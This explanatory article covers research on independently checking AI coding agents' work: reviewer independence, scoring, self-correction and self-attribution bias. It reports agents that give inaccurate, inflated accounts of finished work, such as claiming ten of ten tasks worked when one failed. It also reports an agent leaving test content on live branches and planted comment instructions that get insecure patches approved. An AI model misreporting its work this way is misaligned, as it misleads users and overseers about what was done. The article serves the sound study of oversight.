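# Independent verification of AI agent outputs

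## What it means to check an agent's work independently

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next, usually without a person watching each step. When it stops, it writes a report of what it did, which is often all a person reads before accepting the work. Independent verification means that something other than the agent determines whether the work is correct. The checker can be a new session of the same model, a different model, a program such as a compiler or a test suite, or a person. Much of the research concerns software, where a checker can run the code and see the result, but the same problem arises with documents and data analyses.

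### A small task and a false report of success

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to lift a limit on search results by raising a service's default from 100 results to 20,000. It then told the user to refresh the page and search again to see every high and critical entry. The agent had made the edit, but the page's code explicitly asked the service for 100 results with each request, which overrode the new default.

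The agent that made the edit is the *author agent*. The *artifact* is the work itself, here the edit, though it could also be a document or a data analysis. The *trajectory* is the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and determines when its work counts as finished. A *reviewer* is a model that judges the artifact. In this case, the user judged it instead.

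A reviewer who looked only at the edit would probably have passed it, since the new number is correct. The fault is in code the agent didn't change. To find it, a checker has to start from the request and trace a search from the page to the service, or run a search that should return more than 100 results and count them.

Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). This figure measures the accuracy of the reports, not the quality of the work. One agent reported fourteen items on a to-do list that held ten, but the files it had created were fine. An agent can also describe unfinished work accurately. More worryingly, in a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69%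 overstated what the work achieved. The mix may differ among claims that nobody caught.

Agents' inaccurate reports also tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, nine of the final reports on building or improving an agent conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest that checking should focus on claims of success, since admissions of failure are mostly reliable.

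Asking the same agent to look again is not an independent check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked the agent to check, item by item, that a feature was complete. The agent answered that 10 of 10 tasks were in place and the whole chain worked. The developer then used the feature and got an error about a missing database column. One case proves little about self-checking in general, but it shows that an agent can review its own work and still miss a fault.

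### What a reviewer can be independent of

A reviewer can be separate from the agent whose work it checks in one respect but closely tied to it in another. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, draws the clearest distinctions.

Context independence means that the reviewer cannot see the conversation that produced the artifact. Song expresses this as conditioning the findings on the artifact alone, P(findings | artifact), instead of on both the artifact and the conversation's transcript G, P(findings | artifact, G). A *finding* is one fault that the reviewer reports. In practice, the harness opens a new session, called a *fresh context*, for the reviewer. In the search example, the transcript would include the author agent's confident message that the new default solves the problem, and a reviewer who reads that message may adopt its conclusion.

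Temporal independence means that the reviewer has no memory of earlier review rounds on the same artifact. Structural independence means that the reviewer does not work under the author agent and has no reason to defer to it. A helper that the author agent starts and briefs may not qualify. Model independence means that the reviewer uses a different model from the author agent, typically one from another developer. Song adds that different models may still share training data or make the same mistakes.

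Song treats whether the reviewer sees the original request as a separate choice. Withholding the conversation removes the author agent's account of its work, but withholding the request too removes the standard the work has to meet. In the search example, a reviewer without the request would have nothing to object to.

The last option is to check the work without a model. An *executable check* runs a program and uses the result as the verdict, such as whether the code compiles or a test passes. A confident closing message from the agent has no effect on that result. However, the agent being checked often wrote the test, and a pass does not by itself show that the work is correct.

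These properties come in many combinations, so "independent review" is a loose label. *VeriHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a fixed model plus a harness of tools, memory and an operating loop. Its verifier uses the same model with a different harness, and the final judgement takes place in a fresh context. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a different model, which they call a critic, to check the work. The critic also starts in a fresh context, and it can run its own tests in the author agent's workspace but is not permitted to change the work. Good results for one arrangement may not hold for the other.

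*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) points out that an agent can follow an exemplary workflow and still deliver a wrong change because it misunderstood how the existing code behaves or what the task requires. A reviewer can catch such an error only if it does not share the misunderstanding. Starting the reviewer with a fresh context removes whatever the author agent picked up while working, but not what the model learned in training, which is the argument for checking with a different model or without a model.

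Whether independent checking is worth the effort depends on how hard it is compared with doing the task. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, but confirming that someone else's data-processing program works can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation makes checking easier, since a checker with a good set of test cases can judge any number of solutions quickly.

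### Older sources of the idea

Software engineers argued over this long before language models. In *The Psychology of Testing*, a section of his textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, Glenford Myers defined testing as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors", rejecting the view that it shows a program to be correct. He advised testers to start by assuming that the errors are there, because people steer towards the goals they set themselves, and a tester who hopes to see no errors will tend to see none. For the same reason, he wrote in *Software Testing Principles*, from the same book, that testers must write down the expected output beforehand; otherwise they will mistake a plausible wrong result for a right one.

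Myers also held that programmers should avoid testing their own programs. His second reason, quoted in the University of Auckland's *Software Quality* (2015) lecture notes, was that a programmer who has misread the specification will probably carry the same misreading into the tests. This happens regardless of motive, so even an honest and energetic programmer would miss the fault.

The two reasons call for different remedies when the author is a language model. If the concern is motive, the remedy is *adversarial framing*, which tells a reviewer to assume the work is wrong and find out how. A *balanced review* instead asks for an even-handed verdict. If the concern is misreading, the remedy is a fresh context or another model. Myers was writing about people, and only experiments can show whether language models have the weakness that his change of goal was meant to correct.

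Builders of spacecraft and military systems made an institution of the same concern, under the name independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification asks whether the software matches its specification, and validation asks whether the system meets its operational goals. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) split independence into three parts:

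- Technical independence: the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem, which the Council also calls a "fresh viewpoint". They use their own tools where they can, and put any shared tools through extra tests so that a common tool does not hide an error.
- Managerial independence: the checkers answer to a different organisation, choose what to examine and how, and present their findings to the developers and to management at the same time.
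- Financial independence: the developers do not control the checkers' budget and cannot starve the review.

NASA's *SWE-141*, a requirement in the agency's software handbook, still makes IV&V compulsory for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime and for several smaller classes of mission. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers readers to IEEE 1012, the engineering profession's standard on the subject, for further definitions. The standard dates from 1986, and the current edition is IEEE (2025).

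An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) grades five arrangements by their independence. In "classical" IV&V, independence is rigorous in all three respects. It is minimal in all three in the "embedded" form, where the checkers belong to the development organisation and attend the same reviews as the developers. According to the annex, checkers from inside the company may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that led the developers to miss it, which is Myers's second reason applied to a department instead of a single programmer.

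The National Research Council reported the US Air Force's experience that the further a checking team is from daily development, the longer its findings take to arrive. It also noted that internal teams have more staff who already know the system. A reviewer in a fresh context has a similar disadvantage when it has to work out an unfamiliar codebase from scratch.

The three parts of independence apply fairly well to agents by analogy. Technical independence corresponds to a fresh context and tests that the author agent did not write. Managerial independence would mean that the harness, not the author agent, starts the review and receives its findings unfiltered. Financial independence would mean that the author agent cannot use up the time and computing budget set aside for the review. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the old rules rely on different people bringing different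 assumptions. A second session of the same model meets the literal requirement for technical independence because it took no part in the work, but it may well have the same assumptions built in that the rule is meant to avoid.

### Scoring a check

Three rates describe how well a check works. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the check reports. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound artifacts that the check flags as faulty.

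In a simplified example, 20 of 100 code changes are faulty, each with one fault. The reviewer has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Twelve of the reviewer's 20 flags are right, so precision is 60%. Of the 80 changes the reviewer accepts, 8 (10%) are faulty. Accepting every change would have given a fault rate of 20%, so this fairly mediocre reviewer halves the fault rate, but somebody has to look into 8 false alarms.

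A reviewer's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also depends on how good the author agent is. If a share b of changes are faulty and the reviewer has recall r and false alarm rate f, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). Suppose the author agent improves until only 5% of its changes are faulty. Out of 1,000 changes, the same reviewer, with 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, now flags 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so its precision falls to 24%.

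Recall means little on its own, because a reviewer that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Many papers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 60% in the table above. Precision and recall can improve together. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to find unfaithful claims in work reports, it flagged 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were right. When they told the same model where to look, using instructions built around the patterns of false claims they had catalogued, its recall rose to 87% and its precision to 91%.

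All these rates also depend on a list of the real faults, which may be wrong or incomplete. Song measured reviewers against 150 errors planted in 30 artifacts and counted every other finding as false, even if it correctly identified a defect nobody had planted, which makes precision look lower than it is. Song's automatic matching could also credit a finding that pointed to the right line without naming the error, which would make precision look higher than it is.

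### Finding the fault, repairing it and ending up with better work

A check can detect errors in an agent's work without improving it. Three runs from Zhang and colleagues show where this can happen.

In one task, the author agent had to write a pattern that picks out dates in a log file. It tested the pattern and declared the work complete. The critic then tried a line with the date before the IP address, and the pattern missed the date. The author agent revised the pattern and passed the external grading, which the same model failed without a critic. In a second task, about cancelling jobs that run in parallel, the critic confirmed that cleanup was unfinished after a cancellation, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the author agent completed a repair. In the third run, which had no critic, the harness prompted the author agent to recheck a working deployment before finishing.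 The agent rechecked it by pushing test content to the live branches. It left the content there and failed the task, which the same model passed without the prompt to recheck.

Published results often answer only one of the questions that these runs raise. Song counts the planted errors that reviewers find, but not what happens afterward. Zhang and colleagues count the tasks in their coding benchmarks that pass grading after the author agent has revised its work. Their figure combines the effects of detection, repair and any damage done in the process, so it is not interchangeable with Song's.

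The number of faults a reviewer finds can exceed the number by which the total falls. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty, and flags 12 of the faulty changes and 8 sound ones. The author agent acts on all 20 flags, repairs 9 of the 12 faulty changes and breaks 2 of the 8 sound ones. The work still has the 8 faulty changes that the reviewer missed and the 3 that the agent failed to repair, plus the 2 that it broke. That makes 13 faulty changes, only 7 fewer than before, although the reviewer found 12.

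## Why agents check their own work poorly

The easiest reviewer to set up for an agent's work is the agent itself, because in the session where it did the work it already has the request, the files and the output of every command. Researchers have proposed four explanations for why it still misses faults, and these differ in how much a fresh context could help.

- Anchoring on earlier reasoning: a language model writes text that follows on from whatever its context contains, including the author agent's own claims of success. A fresh context removes those claims.
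- Leniency towards text marked as its own: a chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that separate the user's turns from its own. It may judge the same code more kindly when the code stands in one of its own turns. A fresh context should remove this too, because the code then arrives in the user's turn.
- Preference for its own style: a model may rate a text highly because the text resembles what it would have written. The artifact keeps its style wherever it goes, so a fresh context changes nothing.
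- Missing knowledge: the model may not know the fact that makes the work wrong, and a second session of the same model won't know it either.

If anchoring and leniency cause most of the checking errors, a new session of the same model is a good remedy. If style and missing knowledge cause most of them, the check needs a different model, a source to consult, or a program to run.

### Early work on self-correction

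In 2023 several groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure without outside help in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and listed any problems, then answered again with that list in view. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before review and after two rounds of review, on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

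| Model | Maths, first answer | Maths, after two rounds | Everyday knowledge, first answer | Everyday knowledge, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

All the models except GPT-3.5 answered samples of only 200 questions, so GPT-4-Turbo's small drops amount to two or three questions and could be chance, but no model improved. The earlier studies had found gains partly because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept models from changing answers that were already right. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

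Excessive leniency would not produce these drops, because a reviewer that leaves wrong answers alone doesn't lower accuracy. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suspected that the request to review had led the models to change their answers, especially on the everyday questions, where the wrong options often look relevant.

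A poor first prompt could also make self-correction look more effective than it was. Madaan and colleagues reported that scores rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after self-correction on a task in which the model writes text containing a set of required words, but their review prompt explained the task better than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

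Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found the same two flaws in much of the literature up to May 2024. No study they surveyed showed that, under fair conditions, a model could correct its answers using feedback it was prompted to give itself, except on tasks unusually well suited to the method. One such task is naming politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name as a separate question. They concluded that models have difficulty finding their errors, since models revise their answers well when given reliable feedback.

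These results show that a model's review of its own answer was often useless, but not why. Neither study compared a review in the same conversation with one in a fresh context, so the reviews might have failed because of the earlier conversation or because the models lacked the necessary knowledge.

### The same error in a different turn

Asking a model about its error separately can help show whether it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly or committed to an answer too early. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with further false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. On these questions, at least, the models mostly had the knowledge they needed but committed to an answer too early.

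Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made the comparison more exact by changing only whose turn contained the error. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the text goes on to state that the answer is 3. In one version the wrong answer is in the user's turn and the model replies to it. In the other it is in the model's own turn, and the model carries on from there. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

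blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's rate of correct answers falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's and 28% of the time when it was its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 maths word problems with errors inserted by another model, and 448 problems with errors from real model-written solutions.

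Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Retraining a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Two things limit how far this applies to agents. Current agents generally run on reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models had a small or even negative blind spot. The test also measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted, so its results are weaker evidence about an agent that has just been told to check its work.

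Tsui also tested models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The models may have missed many of the rest because they didn't know the right answer. The much higher rates for ChatGPT and GPT-4 came from questions chosen to expose mistakes of this kind, so they are a poor guide to ordinary errors.

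### Ratings of the model's own code

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to code review. A model wrote a patch for a real software issue and rated its correctness, either in the same response or when the user asked for a rating in the next turn. In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new context. The issue's test suite determined whether each patch worked.

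The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. Most of the drop came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches.

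The bias also affected decisions to accept code. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write insecure code in the software's comments, and kept the patches in which the model followed them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

Telling the model who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings. In a new context, average ratings for patches labeled "you wrote this" and "another model wrote this" were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Disguising the author's name therefore does little good if the harness leaves the patch in the author agent's conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they came from its own previous turn, AUROC stayed at 0.99, so a patch's position in the conversation was not enough to cause the bias either. The bias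 was strongest when the model had written the text and the conversation also presented it as the model's own.

Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help. This seems to conflict with the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models, but the two tests measure different things. Reasoning training may teach a model to notice an error while it is working without making it stricter about a finished patch. Tsui also inserted errors that the model had not made, and Khullar and colleagues found the weakest bias in such cases.

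This is the best-controlled evidence for checking work in a fresh context, because the task and the patch stayed the same while the layout of the conversation changed. However, the experiment used short exchanges rather than long sessions in which an agent runs dozens of commands, and it had the model give a score instead of a list of faults.

### Preference for a familiar style

A model can favour its own writing without any record of having written it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. The researchers showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model and asked which was better. In a separate prompt, they asked which one the model had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, and all three models favoured their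 own summaries disproportionately. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew roughly in proportion to that ability.

The judging prompts left out the conversation in which the model had written the summary. The models were therefore already judging in a fresh context, and starting another one would not have removed the preference.

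It is less clear how much of models' preference for their own answers is real. A model may choose its own wrong answer because it judges that question badly, and it might have chosen the same answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested for this with a control group and found that, across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control baseline. Some bias remained on certain tasks, including translation and following instructions. The models in the summary experiment were also inconsistent judges. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs when the order of the summaries was swapped, and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

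Choosing between two summaries differs from looking for a fault in one code change, where style may matter less. For now, self-preference is a fairly weak reason to use a different model as the reviewer.

### The pull of earlier reasoning

Besides the finished patch, a long agent session contains plans, failed attempts, command output and the agent's explanations of them. *Contextual Drag* (2026) raises the possibility that a wrong draft pulls a model's later reasoning towards similar errors even after the model has correctly rejected the draft. If so, an instruction to check the draft carefully would not be enough while the draft remained in the context.

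Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. This is surprising, because an agent has less information before it starts. Anchoring or leniency towards finished work could explain the result, but it doesn't show which.

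The conversation history can also be useful. *A-ProS* (2026) tested models on programming contest problems, where a judging system reports whether each submitted program passes. The models had one attempt and three chances to revise. Of 47 problems, a pairing of GPT-5 and DeepSeek solved 19 (40.4%) when it kept the conversation and 14 (29.8%) when the researchers cleared it before each revision. The sample is small, but it is plausible that a model is less likely to repeat failed attempts it can see. Keeping the history made the same type of failure about three times less likely to recur.

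The contest models repaired programs after receiving a reliable verdict from outside, whereas a reviewer has to reach its own verdict. A harness can therefore reasonably give the reviewer a fresh context and leave the history with the author agent, which has to make the repair.

### A direct comparison of fresh and same-session review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared the two kinds of review on the same artifacts. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each received five planted errors: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, something unsuited to the intended environment, something the audience could misread, and an important omission. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. Another credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

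The same model then reviewed every artifact under four conditions, three times each, for 360 reviews in all:

- A single same-session review had the full history of the work.
- A repeated same-session review had the history and the first review as well.
- A subagent, a helper working in a new session, had the original request and the artifact.
- A fresh session had only the artifact.

A program matched the findings to the 150 planted errors by location, shared keywords and type of error. Song's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. The table gives averages over the artifacts, in percent. The last column compares each F1 score with the fresh session's. It gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of review were equally good. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

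| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 | – |
| Single same-session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 25.7, 28.6, excluded | 0.26 |
| Subagent with request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 | 0.057 |
| Repeated same-session | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 | 0.004 |

The fresh session clearly beat the repeated review, which had the lowest precision of the four conditions. It led a single same-session review by only 1.5 points, and the same-session review found slightly more of the planted errors. No condition did well, and even the fresh session missed nearly three-quarters of the errors.

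In the first version of the paper, Song made stronger claims. Song stated that the ranking held in every run, but the fresh session came first only in the first run. Song had tested only that run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and significantly outperformed all three alternatives. Song later found in the records that, in one of the three runs of single same-session review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded the run. Its F1 was only 19.4%, so it had made same-session review look worse. With the run included, all three comparisons would be significant.

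The other runs are not known to be clean, because a host session copied the reviews into structured files and no raw model output survives. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which reuses these reviews, adds that in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song also says that every review ran in a separate process with its own context and that nothing carried over, which seems inconsistent with the conditions in which the reviewer had the full history.

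Even if the records are sound, the fresh reviewer's small gain over same-session review could come from losing either the conversation or the original request, because the experiment removed both. The closest test of context alone compares the single same-session review with the subagent, since both had the request but only the same-session reviewer had the history. The subagent did worse, with an F1 of 23.8% against 27.1%, though Song did not test that difference for significance.

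The results are also harder to interpret because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, while the fresh session and the subagent wrote in English. The model may reason better in English, which would favor those reviews, but the matching program may have scored them too low because it compared keywords with a Korean list of errors.

Song also used fresh sessions to check the draft of the paper. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. It missed invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 references, which a later session caught when it focused on the references. The first version still credited Tsui with figures that Song later found were not in Tsui's paper. A reviewer with only the artifact can notice that two of its numbers don't match, but can't tell that a citation is false without looking at the source.

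The case for a fresh context alone therefore rests mainly on the ratings that Khullar and colleagues collected, which show that a model judges its own patch more accurately outside the conversation in which it wrote the patch. These experiments have not yet shown that a fresh session finds more faults than one review in the original session. Song's results suggest that a second review is better done in a new session than in the old one, subject to the doubts about the records. A fresh review in that experiment also took in only about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with more than 50,000 for a typical working session.

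## What the reviewer should see

A reviewer in a fresh context has no information about the work until the harness gives it something to read or run. Choosing what to give creates a *context asymmetry*, a deliberate difference between the information the author agent had and what the reviewer gets. The harness can provide or withhold five items.

| Item | What withholding it prevents | Faults that withholding it hides |
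|---|---|---|
| The task: what the user asked for | The reviewer accepts a bad instruction because the user gave it | Missing features, and working code that does the wrong thing |
| The changes: the lines the agent added, altered or removed | The reviewer looks only at the edited lines and takes over the agent's approach | Needless edits, and insecure code that still produces the right output |
| The running environment: the files, the installed software and the means to run them | The reviewer damages the work, or spends a lot on running it | Errors that appear only when the program runs, or in files the agent did not edit |
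| The author's claims: its closing report, its description of the changes and its code comments | The reviewer adopts the agent's confidence | False statements in the report, and assumptions the agent stated but never tested |
| The trajectory | The agent's reasoning pulls the reviewer along, or the length of the record buries the important details | Skipped checks, side effects outside the changed files, and instructions the user gave midway |

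The items a reviewer could be shown overlap. A trajectory usually contains the task and most of the author's claims, and code changes come with any comments the author wrote in the code. Withholding the closing report therefore doesn't hide every claim from the reviewer.

### A correct change that looks wrong

Suppose a web shop's software books parcel collections with a delivery company and retries the request up to three times if no answer arrives. The user asks an agent to tidy up this code. During the session, the user mentions that the delivery company books a new collection for every request it receives, even when its answer gets lost, so the agent removes the retries.

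This looks like a mistake to a reviewer who has the original request and the changes, because one lost answer now leaves the shop without a confirmed booking. Access to the running environment could make the change look even worse. If the reviewer tests the code against a stand-in for the delivery company's server that drops the first answer, the old code succeeds and the new code fails. The reviewer then reports a fault, and if the author agent acts on the report, the shop goes back to ordering two vans for one parcel.

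The author's closing report might explain the removal, but the reviewer would need the trajectory to tell whether the explanation is true, because only the trajectory contains the user's own words.

### The task and the surrounding code

Some developers don't even tell the reviewer what the task was. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes how Cognition uses a separate agent to review code written by Devin, its coding agent. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a set of changes submitted for approval), and about 58% of the bugs are severe. Cognition found that the review worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand.

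Yan argues that a reviewer without the specification has to infer the code's purpose, so it may question something the user was wrong to ask for, such as an insecure design. The reviewer also has a shorter context, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. Context length is a good reason to leave out hours of trajectory, but the request is usually short. Yan's account is also a company's description of its own product, and it gives no figures for a reviewer that had the context.

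A reviewer who doesn't see the task can miss violations of its instructions. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent had to remove layout warnings from a document by swapping words, using only synonyms from a list. The agent confirmed that the document compiled cleanly, but it had made swaps that the list did not allow. A reviewer without the task would probably have approved the document. Song's fresh reviewer did slightly better without the request than with it, but many of the errors planted in that experiment, such as wrong facts and contradictions, were visible in the artifact itself.

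A reviewer that doesn't know what the user wanted may also raise objections that nobody needs. Lin, Liang and colleagues examined developers' responses to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, in a study cited in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. Some of the rejected comments were false, redundant or out of scope, and others conflicted with what the developers intended or with how the project worked. The 56.3% is not a false alarm rate, because developers can reject a comment that is correct.

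Changed lines are also hard to understand without the code around them. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding neighbouring code and similar past changes raised one score by 3.76 percentage points when the model could list several issues, but by only 1.16 points when it had to choose one main issue.

Extra code helps a reviewer only if it is relevant. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a test of automatic code review, includes a case in which a search program chose the extra code in advance and picked mostly unrelated passages. Reviewers given those passages reliably caught only problems visible in the changed lines, such as misspellings and style violations. An agent that looks up code as it needs it has an advantage here, which is a reason to give the reviewer the running environment rather than a fixed set of files.

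A reviewer that can run the work can also find faults that are hard to see by reading. In another run from Zhang and colleagues, an author agent translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and its own comparisons of the two versions passed. The critic then tried a transaction that took an account below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, but the COBOL field had no room for one, so the record came out one character too long. The author agent reproduced the problem, fixed it and passed the external grading, which the same model failed without a critic.

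### The author's claims

A confident false statement can nearly stop a weak reviewer from finding anything. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested how well two small open models detect code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong method or a class with too many jobs. Roughly 18% of the 700 code samples contained a smell. In one version of the prompt, the user said the code had passed an automatic analysis with no warnings, so the smell was definitely absent.

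The table gives each model's recall, in percent, after this statement. It also gives recall with a different prompt that labelled the user's statement an unverified claim and told the model to collect evidence from the code before reaching a verdict.

| Smell | Llama-3.1-8B, false statement | Llama-3.1-8B, evidence first | Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, false statement | Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
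| Class with too many jobs | 18 | 43 | 3 | 56 |
| Method that relies too much on another class | 0 | 59 | 0 | 39 |
| Class that only stores data | 2 | 52 | 2 | 35 |
| Overlong method | 4 | 56 | 0 | 63 |

The effect is large, but the false statement may not be its only cause. The same prompt asked the model to assign a severity of "none", so a model that reported no smell was also following an instruction. The neutral prompt was also a poor baseline. For methods that rely too much on another class, the Qwen model agreed with the false statement every time, and this changed 73% of its verdicts. It must therefore have flagged about 73% of those samples under the neutral prompt, far more than actually contained the smell. Fahad and colleagues note that larger models may behave differently, and the two they tested are far weaker than the models that review agents' work in 2026.

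The problem also occurs in larger models. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that authors' descriptions of their changes can sway automated reviewers and that removing the descriptions helps.

A reviewer can also use an agent's claims to decide where to look. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that worked on cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into structured objects. Developers can register a *hook*, their own function for building a particular kind of object. The agent had to add a way to keep the valid parts of faulty data, and while working, it wrote that its new code would still call registered hooks.

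A reviewer that had read this message tested its claim. It registered a hook that returned an object containing the number 999 for any input, then passed in the number 1. The library's existing method correctly returned 999. The new one returned 1, so it was ignoring the hook. That result looked like a valid conversion, but the reviewer knew from the claim which test would expose the error.

A reviewer may miss a fault if it treats a claim as evidence instead of testing it. The better prompt in the code-smell experiment made this distinction explicit, but it also gave the models a checklist for each smell, which may account for much of the improvement.

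### Instructions, reminders, gates and critics

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of organising the checking, using seven coding models from five developers. They chose about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, and SWE-bench Verified, where they repair real issues in open-source software. Each model attempted every task three times under each design. Without any added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The designs fall into four groups:

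- Initial instructions (two designs) tell the agent before it starts to run its work and read the output, because rereading the code proves little.
- Reminders (three designs) give similar advice during the work, either after each edit or every few turns, up to four times.
- Completion gates (eight designs) send the agent back once when it tries to finish. Some ask it to inspect or run its work. Others tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no such check has taken place.
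- Independent review (four designs) gives the work to a critic in a fresh context. If the critic objects, the author agent revises the work, and the harness accepts the next version without another review.

Zhang and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as making a playable game, a spreadsheet or an interactive chart of sales data. Raters compared each design's output with that of the same model without added checking, and did not know which was which. A design's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

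The table gives gains in percentage points, averaged over the seven models. Costs are multiples of the cost without added checking and include the critic and any revisions.

| Group | Terminal-Bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench gain | SWE-bench cost | VisualBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 | −3.2 |
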